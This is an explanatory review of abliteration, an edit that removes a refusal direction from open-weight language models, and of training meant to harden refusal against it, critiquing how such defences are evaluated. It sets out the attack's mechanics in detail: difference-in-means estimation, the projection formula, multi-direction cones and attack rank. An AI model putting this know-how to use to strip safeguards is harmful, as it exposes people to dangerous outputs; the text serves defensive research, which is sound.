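# Refusal hardening against abliteration, and the problem of testing it fairly

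## How removing one direction disables refusal

Abliteration is an edit to a language model that stops it from refusing harmful requests. It works on open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers set by training) are public, so anyone can run and alter them. The edit involves finding a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and removing it. Refusal hardening is training that tries to make refusal survive this edit. It is hard to tell whether hardening works, because a hardened model can also score well when the tester's attack was weak or the model's replies have become incoherent.

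Chat models learn to refuse late in their training. A developer first trains the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then trains it to hold conversations, solve problems and decline certain requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release of two open-weight models, describes this order. Refusal is learned in the same weights as everything else the model knows, so anyone who has the weights can change how the model refuses.

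A company that serves a model from its own computers has other protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are released, users can switch off any filter outside the model, and nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but that many users lack the skill or the incentive to try.

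Many people try to remove refusal from open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models that appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. The count includes models uncensored by further training as well as by abliteration.

### The refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model uses the list to pick the next token. In gpt-oss the list has 2,880 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the entries.

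The usual way to find the refusal direction is the difference in means. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones (together, the contrast prompts), run the model on both, and record the activations at one chosen place in the network. Average each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1. Call it r. To remove r from an activation h, subtract whatever part of h lies along it:

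h' = h − (h·r)r

Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Say the activations average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so r = (1, 0). Now a harmful prompt produces the activation h = (3.2, 0.7). Its component along r is 3.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.2, and

h' = (3.2, 0.7) − 3.2 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7).

The first coordinate has gone and the second hasn't moved. The same operation sends both averages to (0, 1), so on average the two kinds of prompt now look identical. If the model used to refuse whenever the first coordinate exceeded 2, it will never refuse again. (Harmless prompts, incidentally, started out at 1 on that coordinate and also land on 0. The edit therefore disturbs them a little too, which is one reason to check what else has changed.)

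But suppose refusal also depends on the second coordinate. Harmful and harmless prompts have the same average there, but individual prompts can still differ. For example, harmful ones might sit at 0.7 or 1.3, and harmless ones close to 1. A model that also refused whenever the second coordinate was far from 1 would still refuse at (0, 0.7). The hope behind hardening is that training can make refusal depend on something the edit doesn't change. Extended-refusal training, for instance, tries to do this by changing the form of refusals so that they open with a neutral overview of the topic. An obvious weakness is that an attacker can estimate a new direction from the hardened model.

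### What the experiments measure

Experiments on the edit rely on a handful of measures.

- Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines.
- Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts with which the attacked model complies.
- The harm score is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far a reply fulfils a harmful request.
- Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and serves as a check on general knowledge.
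- Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model gives, on average, to each next token of ordinary text; a jump after an edit points to damage.

Refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be useless without being a refusal. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence and compares it with six others, raises the same concern about the harm score. Evasive, off-topic and garbled replies all count as safe, as does refusing everything. A degenerate model that has in effect stopped answering can therefore get an excellent harm score, and detecting this requires a second kind of measurement, such as over-refusal, MMLU or a coherence check. Who or what scores the replies also matters, particularly when the refusal comes late in a reply.

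### The original finding

The single-direction account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They kept the one candidate direction that did best on separate validation prompts.

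The researchers then tested the effects of removing and adding that direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction at all layers made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. The models normally complied with 100 harmless instructions, but adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removal alone might only show that the researchers had broken something refusal needs, whereas addition shows that the direction can also cause refusal.

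The intervention described so far must be repeated every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues also showed that abliteration proper, a permanent change to the weights that stops every part of the model from writing along r, has mathematically the same effect.

In the paper's tests on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B reached an attack success rate of 79.2%. The edited Llama 2 7B reached 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. Someone who has the weights can leave the system prompt out, so the higher Llama figure is the relevant one, and the lower figure makes the model look more robust than it is.

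The edit did little visible harm elsewhere. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. The paper suggests this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof, say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one, and leave open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on it, and the direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

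### One direction or several

Later work has complicated this picture, though not in a way that gives a defender much comfort.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation, without relying on the difference between two averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of these directions, where a cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basis directions with no negative weights. Cones of up to five dimensions controlled refusal in every model they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

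Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles to each other need not be independent. In the two-dimensional example, removing the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged. In a real network, removing one direction early on can weaken another later, because the layers that follow are not linear. They therefore set the stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this condition. When they removed these together from Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each direction added, and with four it exceeded that of the ordinary difference-in-means attack. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker vary the attack rank, which is the number of independent directions an attack removes.

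Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, sorted the kinds of prompts that models decline into 11 categories. Some prompts concern crime or hate speech, while others are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. The researchers computed a separate difference in means for each category, and the resulting directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

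Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, at the strength the paper reports, each raised the refusal rate above 90% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The style of refusal differed. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced curt expressions of confusion.

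Removing the safety direction had less uniform effects. It suppressed refusals on safety grounds but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on the other kinds of request. In a separate test on harmful prompts that the unedited models had refused, removing the core safety direction reversed only 1.8 to 14.1% of the refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction estimated from all 11 categories together reversed 69.5 to 87.1%. These two results are hard to reconcile, since removing a direction that suppressed safety refusals in the first test should have reversed more of them in the second. Still, the gap between the narrow and the mixed direction is large in all three models, so a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose poor contrast prompts.

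The most recent study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the original account. It measured how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably by adding directions until more stopped helping. For refusals produced by safety training, one direction was enough both to induce refusal and to suppress it, and different methods of choosing that direction could work about equally well. The study also tested refusals on instruction by telling the model to refuse everything and then asking it something harmless, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen2.5-3B's replies incoherent. The evidence is thin, with two small models and 50 prompts per condition, but it fits Joad and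 colleagues' finding that other kinds of refusal remained after they removed the safety direction.

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Many directions can each control refusal, but an attacker doesn't necessarily have to remove them all. Removing one well-chosen direction still seems to disable most ordinary safety refusals.

Arditi and colleagues could not determine whether their direction represented refusal or harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that the two are largely separate in gpt-oss, where the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. If this holds more widely, a model that has lost its refusals may still carry the information that a request is harmful, and defenders could try to connect refusal to that information by another route. However,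 the result comes from one model family and does not show whether training can make such a connection last.

### What the attacker may do, and why the defender moves first

The value of a defence depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. Brugere and colleagues assume a strong attacker with full access to the weights, a private collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time offline. The attacker can try any number of combinations of layer, removal strength and rank. They score the defence against the strongest attack that leaves the model coherent. The defender trains the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts.

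This imbalance comes from open release itself. The operator of a hosted model can respond after an attack succeeds, but the developer of an open-weight model can only add defenses before publication. A single successful edit is enough to defeat them, because others copy it. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often under other accounts, where deleting the original does not remove the copies.

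The defender must also publish only the hardened version, as *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) specifies in its threat model. If the unhardened original is already available, an attacker can use that instead. Brugere and colleagues hardened eight models whose originals were already public, so their experiment tests the method for future releases but does not protect anyone from those eight models.

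Neither paper tests against an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples. *Decoy Direction Optimization* assumes an attacker with limited resources, who can inspect the weights, record activations and edit the model but does no fine-tuning. It argues that this is the right attacker to study because ready-made editing tools that need no training are the main way people strip safeguards from open models. That seems a fair reason to study abliteration separately, but the assumption limits what success can mean. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can only make tampering sufficiently difficult. On that view, hardening against abliteration blocks an easier attack and leaves a more demanding one open.

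*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open models and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. Some newer models might still resist the edit without any special hardening.

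## Extended-refusal training and its original test

Extended-refusal training is a response to how repetitive refusals are. Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat opens its refusals with "I cannot provide" whether someone asks about phishing, organised shoplifting or breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) argues that this repetition makes abliteration so easy.

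If a model always refuses in the same few words, the activations that lead up to a refusal should be similar whatever the request was. Averaging over many harmful prompts keeps what those activations share and cancels the rest, so the difference in means captures the refusal signal, and removing that one direction removes most of it. (*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) later traced this weakness to the gradients of refusal training.) The researchers hoped that a refusal that also discussed the particular request would draw on many features of the model at once, so that no single direction carried it.

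This hypothesis is about activations, but the defence changes only the text the model learns to write, and the training does not use the refusal direction.

### The format and the training data

Each extended refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains why. Suppose someone asks how to copy a parent's signature onto a school report. An ordinary refusal might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An extended refusal could run like this invented example:

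> Schools often ask a parent to sign a report to show that someone at home has read it. Signatures differ from person to person because they are quick, habitual movements.
>
> I'm sorry, but I can't help you copy your father's signature.
>
> Signing for him would mislead the school and might keep him from noticing that you need help.

The researchers took 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections and had GPT-4o write the replies. They instructed it to give a factual account of the general topic without harmful detail, refuse firmly, and explain the refusal on safety and legal grounds. The replies average 111 words and range from 67 to 195. The researchers then added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers so that the model would not learn to refuse everything or lecture people who make harmless requests. They trained each model for three passes through the full set of 10,000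 examples.

### Refusal before and after the attack

Abu Shairah and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B-Chat and two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They attacked each hardened model and its original using Arditi and colleagues' method. They abliterated the model with each candidate direction and kept the direction that reduced refusal most while leaving the model reasonably coherent. They estimated new candidates on the hardened model, so the test covers an attacker who responds to the defence in the simplest way, by running the usual attack again.

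The harmful questions came from CatQA, a set of 550 questions sorted by type of harm. The refusal score is the percentage of replies that another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged safe. The same model also rated coherence, meaning whether a reply was well formed and held together. The researchers also ran MMLU and measured perplexity on 1,000 passages of web text. Each cell below gives the score before and after abliteration.

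| Model | Version | Refusal score (%) | Coherence (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | extended-refusal | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | extended-refusal | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
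| Qwen2.5-1.5B | original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | extended-refusal | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

The attack lowered the original models' scores by 78 to 80 points and the hardened models' scores by 3 to 9. After the attack, the original Llama gave unsafe replies to about 436 of the 550 questions, and the hardened Llama to about 40.

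The highest score after the attack, 96.7 for the hardened 1.5B model, needs the most caution. A second judge scored it 7.4 points lower. The model's perplexity also rose from 26.7 to 49.5, which means roughly that it went from choosing each next word-piece among 27 equally likely options to choosing among about 50. Its MMLU score fell by 5.2 points. The high score therefore partly reflects damage to the model. An attacker would not want a damaged model, which counts somewhat in the defence's favour, but this is different from a healthy model that still refuses.

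If the coherence and refusal scores cover the same replies, incoherent replies explain little of the gap in refusal scores between the hardened and original models after the attack. Even if every incoherent reply was counted as safe, at least 81.8% of the hardened Llama's replies were both safe and coherent (92.7 + 89.1 − 100). The same calculation gives 89.6% for the 3B model and 92.9% for the 1.5B model. The lowest of these figures is about four times the attacked original Llama's refusal score.

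The hardened 3B model gives the clearest result. After the attack it still scored 90.9, 98.7% of its replies were coherent, and it lost only 0.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.6 for the original model. The hardened Llama's perplexity also rose less than the original's (3.4 against 4.4). These results fit poorly with Abu Shairah and colleagues' conclusion that the damage abliteration did to the hardened models is a sign that refusal had become intertwined with general ability. Only the 1.5B model suffered more damage on both MMLU and perplexity when hardened.

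The paper does not measure over-refusal, and it would not show up in any of the paper's usefulness scores. A model can do well on a multiple-choice exam and predict web text accurately while refusing harmless questions. The 5,711 harmless examples should help prevent this, but it is unclear whether they did.

### The coherence filter

When the researchers chose the strongest direction against each model, they excluded any direction that left fewer than 70% of replies coherent. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because someone who removes refusal from a model wants to use it afterwards, and a model that answers in fragments poses little threat.

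The filter can still flatter the defence. Write R(r) for the refusal score after removing direction r, and C(r) for the coherence. The paper reports

R* = the smallest R(r) among directions with C(r) ≥ 70.

Removing some directions can only raise the lowest refusal score or leave it unchanged. Because gibberish tends to be classified as safe, a direction that merely broke the model would have a high refusal score and would not have been selected anyway. The filter changes the result only if it removes a direction that produced more unsafe replies than the one in the table, despite its broken replies.

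Suppose a direction leaves 65% of replies coherent, and half of those comply with the harmful request. About a third of the attacker's questions would then get a usable answer, and someone running the model at home could ask again whenever a reply was garbled. The filter would discard this attack, and the table would instead show one that got unsafe replies to 7% of questions.

The paper gives no refusal scores for the directions its filter dropped, so it doesn't show whether the filter discarded stronger attacks. On the hardened 1.5B model, the filter removed every candidate from two of the five token positions. Among the surviving candidates, the researchers saw a clear trend in which larger reductions in refusal came with more harm to MMLU and perplexity, so it is plausible that the filter removed some stronger attacks. However, the selected directions kept coherence between 89 and 99%,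 well above the filter's minimum. If the hardened Llama had candidates between 70 and 89%, accepting the extra damage gained the attacker nothing.

The filter could affect the results much less for the original models, where the attack reduced refusal to 21% or less with no loss of coherence. Any error it introduced therefore favours the hardened models. A plot of refusal against coherence for every candidate, including those the filter removed, would have shown how much the cut-off matters. In their own tests, Brugere and colleagues handle the same problem less strictly by adding a damage penalty to the score that picks the attack, so that a large drop in refusal can outweigh a small loss of quality.

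### Does the distance between prompts explain the result?

Abu Shairah and colleagues also investigated why the hardened models resisted abliteration. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the final activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured the straight-line distance between the two groups' averages, or centroids.

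| Model | Version | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Refusal score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | original | 112.01 | 83.28 | 25.6% | 20.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | extended-refusal | 74.64 | 60.99 | 18.3% | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 100.88 | 66.99 | 33.6% | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | extended-refusal | 79.59 | 71.94 | 9.6% | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | original | 76.25 | 47.46 | 37.8% | 13.6 |
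| Qwen2.5-1.5B | extended-refusal | 75.02 | 64.98 | 13.4% | 96.7 |

The distance shrank less in the hardened version of every model, and the researchers think this is why those versions are robust. They argue that the attack collapses the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in an ordinary model, while a hardened model preserves the distinction and so keeps refusing.

The Llama rows don't fit that account. After the attack, the original model has a distance of 83.28 and mostly complies, while the hardened model has a distance of 60.99 and mostly refuses. The original's distance after the attack is even larger than the hardened model's before it.

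The distance between the averages seems a poor measure of what the attack removed, even if we look at the change in distance rather than its absolute size. Extended-refusal training by itself had already cut Llama's distance by a third, from 112.01 to 74.64, without losing a single refusal. The attack on the original model cut the distance by only a quarter but removed nearly 80% of the refusals.

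Raw distance is a weak guide even to whether a model can tell two groups apart, because it ignores how spread out each group is. Brugere and colleagues use a better measure, which divides the squared gap between the two averages along the refusal direction by the sum of the two variances along it. If the centroids are 60 apart along that direction and each group has a standard deviation of 10, this gives 3,600/200 = 18, and the groups hardly overlap. With the same distance but a standard deviation of 100, it gives 3,600/20,000 = 0.18, and the groups overlap heavily.

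Even a good measure of separation wouldn't show whether the model still refuses, because a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Suppose the two averages differ by 3 along the direction that triggers refusal and by 4 along a direction at right angles to it that reflects only the topic. The distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Removing the refusal direction reduces it to 4, a drop of only 20% (about as much as in the hardened Llama). The groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model no longer refuses.

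Something close to this may hold in gpt-oss, where the directions for harm and refusal are largely separate. Two later defences deliberately decouple refusal from the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The method in *Decoy Direction Optimization* adds a large artificial difference between the two kinds of prompt, at right angles to the refusal direction. The usual attack then removes mostly this artificial difference, and the model keeps refusing. Brugere and colleagues take the opposite approach to the centroid account, training the model to make harmful and harmless prompts *less* separable along the estimated direction while further training terms preserve refusal.

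The smaller reductions in the table may be a symptom of the attack's failure. They show that the removed direction captured less of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the hardened models. Training could have caused this by spreading out the refusal signal, as the researchers believe, but the attack could also have picked a direction that had little to do with refusal. The researchers already had an abliterated version of each hardened model for every layer and token position they tried, so they could have tested their explanation more fairly by plotting distance against refusal across the versions of a single model.

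### Reply format or extra safety training?

Unlike the originals, the hardened models were trained on thousands of additional harmful prompts with safe replies. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, included no comparison model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so the benefit might have come from the three-part format or just from more safety training.

The training also changed the length of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. In an October 2025 revision of their paper, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured this on 1,000 prompts. Llama's average fell from 183 words to 93, while the averages of the two Qwen models roughly doubled, from 236 to 439 words (3B) and from 227 to 467 (1.5B). The researchers could not say whether the extended refusals, the harmless examples or fine-tuning itself caused the changes.

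The revision adds an experiment that partly separates these causes. The researchers fine-tuned three more copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on one part of the extended refusals, and then abliterated them. The copy trained on the refusal sentences scored 17.8, the copy trained on the neutral overviews scored 81.1, and the copy trained on the ethical reasons scored 86.2. The model trained on the full format had scored 90.9.

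The 17.8 is the most informative number in either version of the paper. The original Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.1 after the same attack, so additional training on short refusals barely helped. This suggests that the content of the replies is what matters, at least for this model. The evidence is still thin, with one model and one training run per variant. The revision also gives no coherence, MMLU or perplexity scores for the three copies, so we can't tell how well they still worked after the attack.

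The model trained only on neutral overviews has a "refusal score" of 81.1, which is odd because it had no extra training in refusing. The judge's instructions, which are printed in the revision, probably explain the score. The judge had to decide whether a text was safe or unsafe, not whether the model had refused, so a bland paragraph on what phishing is would pass. This may be good enough for preventing harm, since a person who asks for criminal advice and gets only a general description gains little.

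But it suggests a different account of why the defence works. The researchers' hypothesis is that training spreads the refusal signal over many dimensions. Perhaps training instead gives the model a second habit, that of meeting harmful questions with harmless generalities, and this habit survives because the attack was aimed at refusal. The revision contains an example that looks like this. Asked about credit card theft, the attacked original 3B model starts to list methods. The attacked hardened model explains that card details are sensitive and that the law protects them, and then breaks down into a string of ones and full stops. It never gets as far as refusing. (With 98.7% of replies coherent, such breakdowns must have been rare for the 3B model in the table.)

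Delaying the refusal can't be essential either, although the revision gives it some importance. The training replies containing only ethical reasons object from the first sentence, and the copy trained on them did better than the copy trained on overviews. Both kinds of reply discuss the specific request from the start, whereas a refusal sentence tends to begin with a stock phrase.

The revision also reports tests unrelated to abliteration. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts meant to trick models into complying, extended-refusal training lowered the success rate from 93.8 to 41.0% against the 3B model, from 90.5 to 44.1% against the 1.5B model, and from 17.8 to 14.0% against Llama. In another test, the researchers trained the original and hardened 3B models further on ordinary harmless data, which is known to weaken refusal. The original's refusal rate dropped substantially within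 a few hundred steps, while the hardened model's was still above 90% after more than 1,400.

These properties are useful, but the tests compare hardened models only with untouched originals. Training on more than 4,000 extra safe replies to harmful prompts could well improve both results, whatever the format of the replies. The copy trained on short refusals would have been the natural comparison, but the researchers used it only in the abliteration tests.

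### A narrow attack and few later tests

The paper's central claim is that extended refusals spread the safety signal across multiple dimensions. The attack removes one dimension at a time, so its failure shows that removing any one of the surviving candidates was not enough. That would be true whether the signal occupied two dimensions or fifty. The obvious way to find out is to vary the attack rank, as Wollschläger and colleagues had done, but the researchers did not. They also did not report how their results depend on the contrast prompts, or try estimating the direction by any method other than the difference in means.

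Abu Shairah and colleagues do not compare their method with any other defence, and write that to their knowledge no earlier work had addressed the removal of the refusal direction. But *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed training models to withstand this kind of removal.

The paper also reports only one training run for each model, and how much results vary between runs depends on the method. When Brugere and colleagues trained seven other defences three times each on Qwen2.5-7B, the standard error of the overall score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was below 0.04 for six of them and almost 0.2 for the seventh. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points that appears in three models, but it could easily explain the 4.7-point gap between the full format and the ethical reasons alone.

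In the first version, the researchers concede that the method may not stop every jailbreak and that long refusals could annoy users. In the revision, they add that nobody knows whether the benefit carries over to models above 7 billion parameters, and that harmless fine-tuning still moderately lowered the hardened model's refusal rate. They also warn that a model trained to justify itself may produce persuasive moral arguments based on poor reasoning, and that if the method does scatter the refusal signal, researchers who study a model's internals will find it harder to locate the features that matter for safety.

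As of late 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the original test. Brugere and colleagues include extended-refusal training in their survey of defences, noting that it was tested against one type of abliteration attack, with no rival defence and no repeated runs, but it isn't among the seven defences they trained and attacked themselves. *Decoy Direction Optimization* also leaves it out of the trained defences it uses for comparison. The closest work to a follow-up is by Labunets, who varied the opening words of short refusals in a model with 1 billion parameters and found that more variety weakened the attack, though variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence. This supports the idea that uniform refusals are fragile, but the experiment did not use the three-part format.

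## Why refusals that begin alike are easier to remove

Extended-refusal training assumes that stock refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. Labunets asks why training would concentrate it, and looks for an explanation in the first token of the refusals a model learns from.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and called this shallow safety alignment. They gave the same harmful answers to chat models and their base models (the same networks before chat and safety training), then compared the two models' predictions at every token. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

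They also tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from ordinary text how such sentences usually continue, so safety training could prevent many harmful replies just by teaching it the opening. The chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

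*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but some newer methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did at positions 20 to 100. The reasoning-based training in *SAVeR²* (2026) changed a model's predictions on safety prompts throughout the reply. An explanation based on the first token may fit such models less well.

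### How the first token pushes the activations

To choose the next token, a model compares its last-layer activation h with an output vector w_k for each token k in its vocabulary. It turns the resulting scores into probabilities p_k. Suppose a training example requires the reply to begin with token r. The change in h that would raise the probability of r fastest points along

w_r − Σ p_k w_k.

This is a push towards the output vector of the required token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

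For a small example, give "I", "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" an axis each, in that order. The model is certain to answer one harmful prompt with "Sure" and another with "Here". If both replies must now begin with "I", the pushes are

(1, 0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1).

The two pushes share the component along "I", and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Over many prompts with many different wrong openings, the "I" component adds up while the rest partly averages out. But if the second reply must begin with "Sorry" instead, its push becomes (0, 1, 0, −1), which is at right angles to the first.

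When the openings vary, the pushes still have something in common. If the model had been about to say "Sure" both times, the pushes towards "I" and "Sorry" would be (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), which both move away from "Sure".

The formula also helps explain why the first token matters more than later ones. The required token's vector enters the push with weight 1 − p_r. This weight is 0.98 if the model gives "I" a probability of 2% at the start of a reply, but only 0.02 if it already gives "can't" a probability of 98% after "I'm sorry, but I". Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove more generally that when a base model is nearly certain how a refusal will continue, the later tokens contribute little to training. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few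 positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so later tokens still contribute something.

Training changes activations only indirectly, by changing the weights, so Labunets checked whether real training steps behave as the formula suggests. The test used OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each harmful prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a reply, recorded how the activations changed, and reset the weights. At layer 7, steps towards the model's own refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average. Steps towards random English words, or towards the replies the model gave with its refusal direction removed, moved them the opposite way.

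The main direction of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. The steps also started from a model that already refuses, so they show where more refusal training would push it, which is indirect evidence of how the refusal direction first arose. The model's published checkpoints (copies saved between training stages) add only a little evidence, because the stages differ in much besides refusals. Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base version. One was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies, and later stages kept nearly the same direction.

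### Stable rank

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank. Write the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. Then

sr(M) = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²_2.

The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries, which is the total squared length of the rows. The denominator is the largest part of that total along any single direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions.

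The ordinary rank of a matrix counts a direction even if the rows barely extend along it. A matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has an ordinary rank of 2, but its stable rank is 101/100 = 1.01, because almost all of its squared magnitude lies along the first axis. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) gives this reason for preferring stable rank.

Labunets's central lemma applies the measure to the training targets. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. For N refusals, the squares add up to N. Refusals that begin alike have identical rows, and refusals that begin differently have perpendicular ones. The most that can lie along a single direction is therefore the number of refusals with the commonest first token, c_max, and

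sr = N / c_max = 1 / (frequency of the commonest first token).

If 80 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 100/80 = 1.25, whether the other 20 all start with "Sorry" or with 20 different words. If four openings are equally common, the stable rank is 100/25 = 4. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset therefore raises the stable rank only slightly. The way to raise it further is to make the most common opening a smaller share of the dataset.

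The stable rank for real models is close to its minimum of 1. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", which gives a stable rank of about 1.005. Qwen3-8B began 94.4% with "I" or "As", so its stable rank is between 1.06 and 2.12, depending on how that share splits between the two words. These figures describe the models' replies, not their training data. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which favours these openings.

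The lemma is exact for the targets, but extending it to activations requires assumptions, because the model's current predictions also shape the push and the signal has to travel back through the layers. In an idealised case, where each layer acts as the same linear map on every example, Labunets proves that a layer can change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any direction. Even a mild κ of 2 allows a factor of 4 per layer and 65,536 over eight layers, so the theorem alone gives only a weak bound, and the real effect has to be measured.

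A low stable rank does not by itself show that refusals are repetitive, either. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, found low stable rank in the activations of every block of a small language model during ordinary training. To attribute it to the refusals' openings, one has to vary them and see what changes.

### Three experiments on one small model

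Labunets did this in three ways, all with OLMo-2 1B.

The simplest experiment involved no training or attack. Labunets took a fixed set of 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with a reply beginning with "I", and assigned each a new short refusal drawn at random from a pool. The pool held between 1 and 16 phrases, each with a different first token. Labunets then computed the gradients, which show how training on these openings would push the model.

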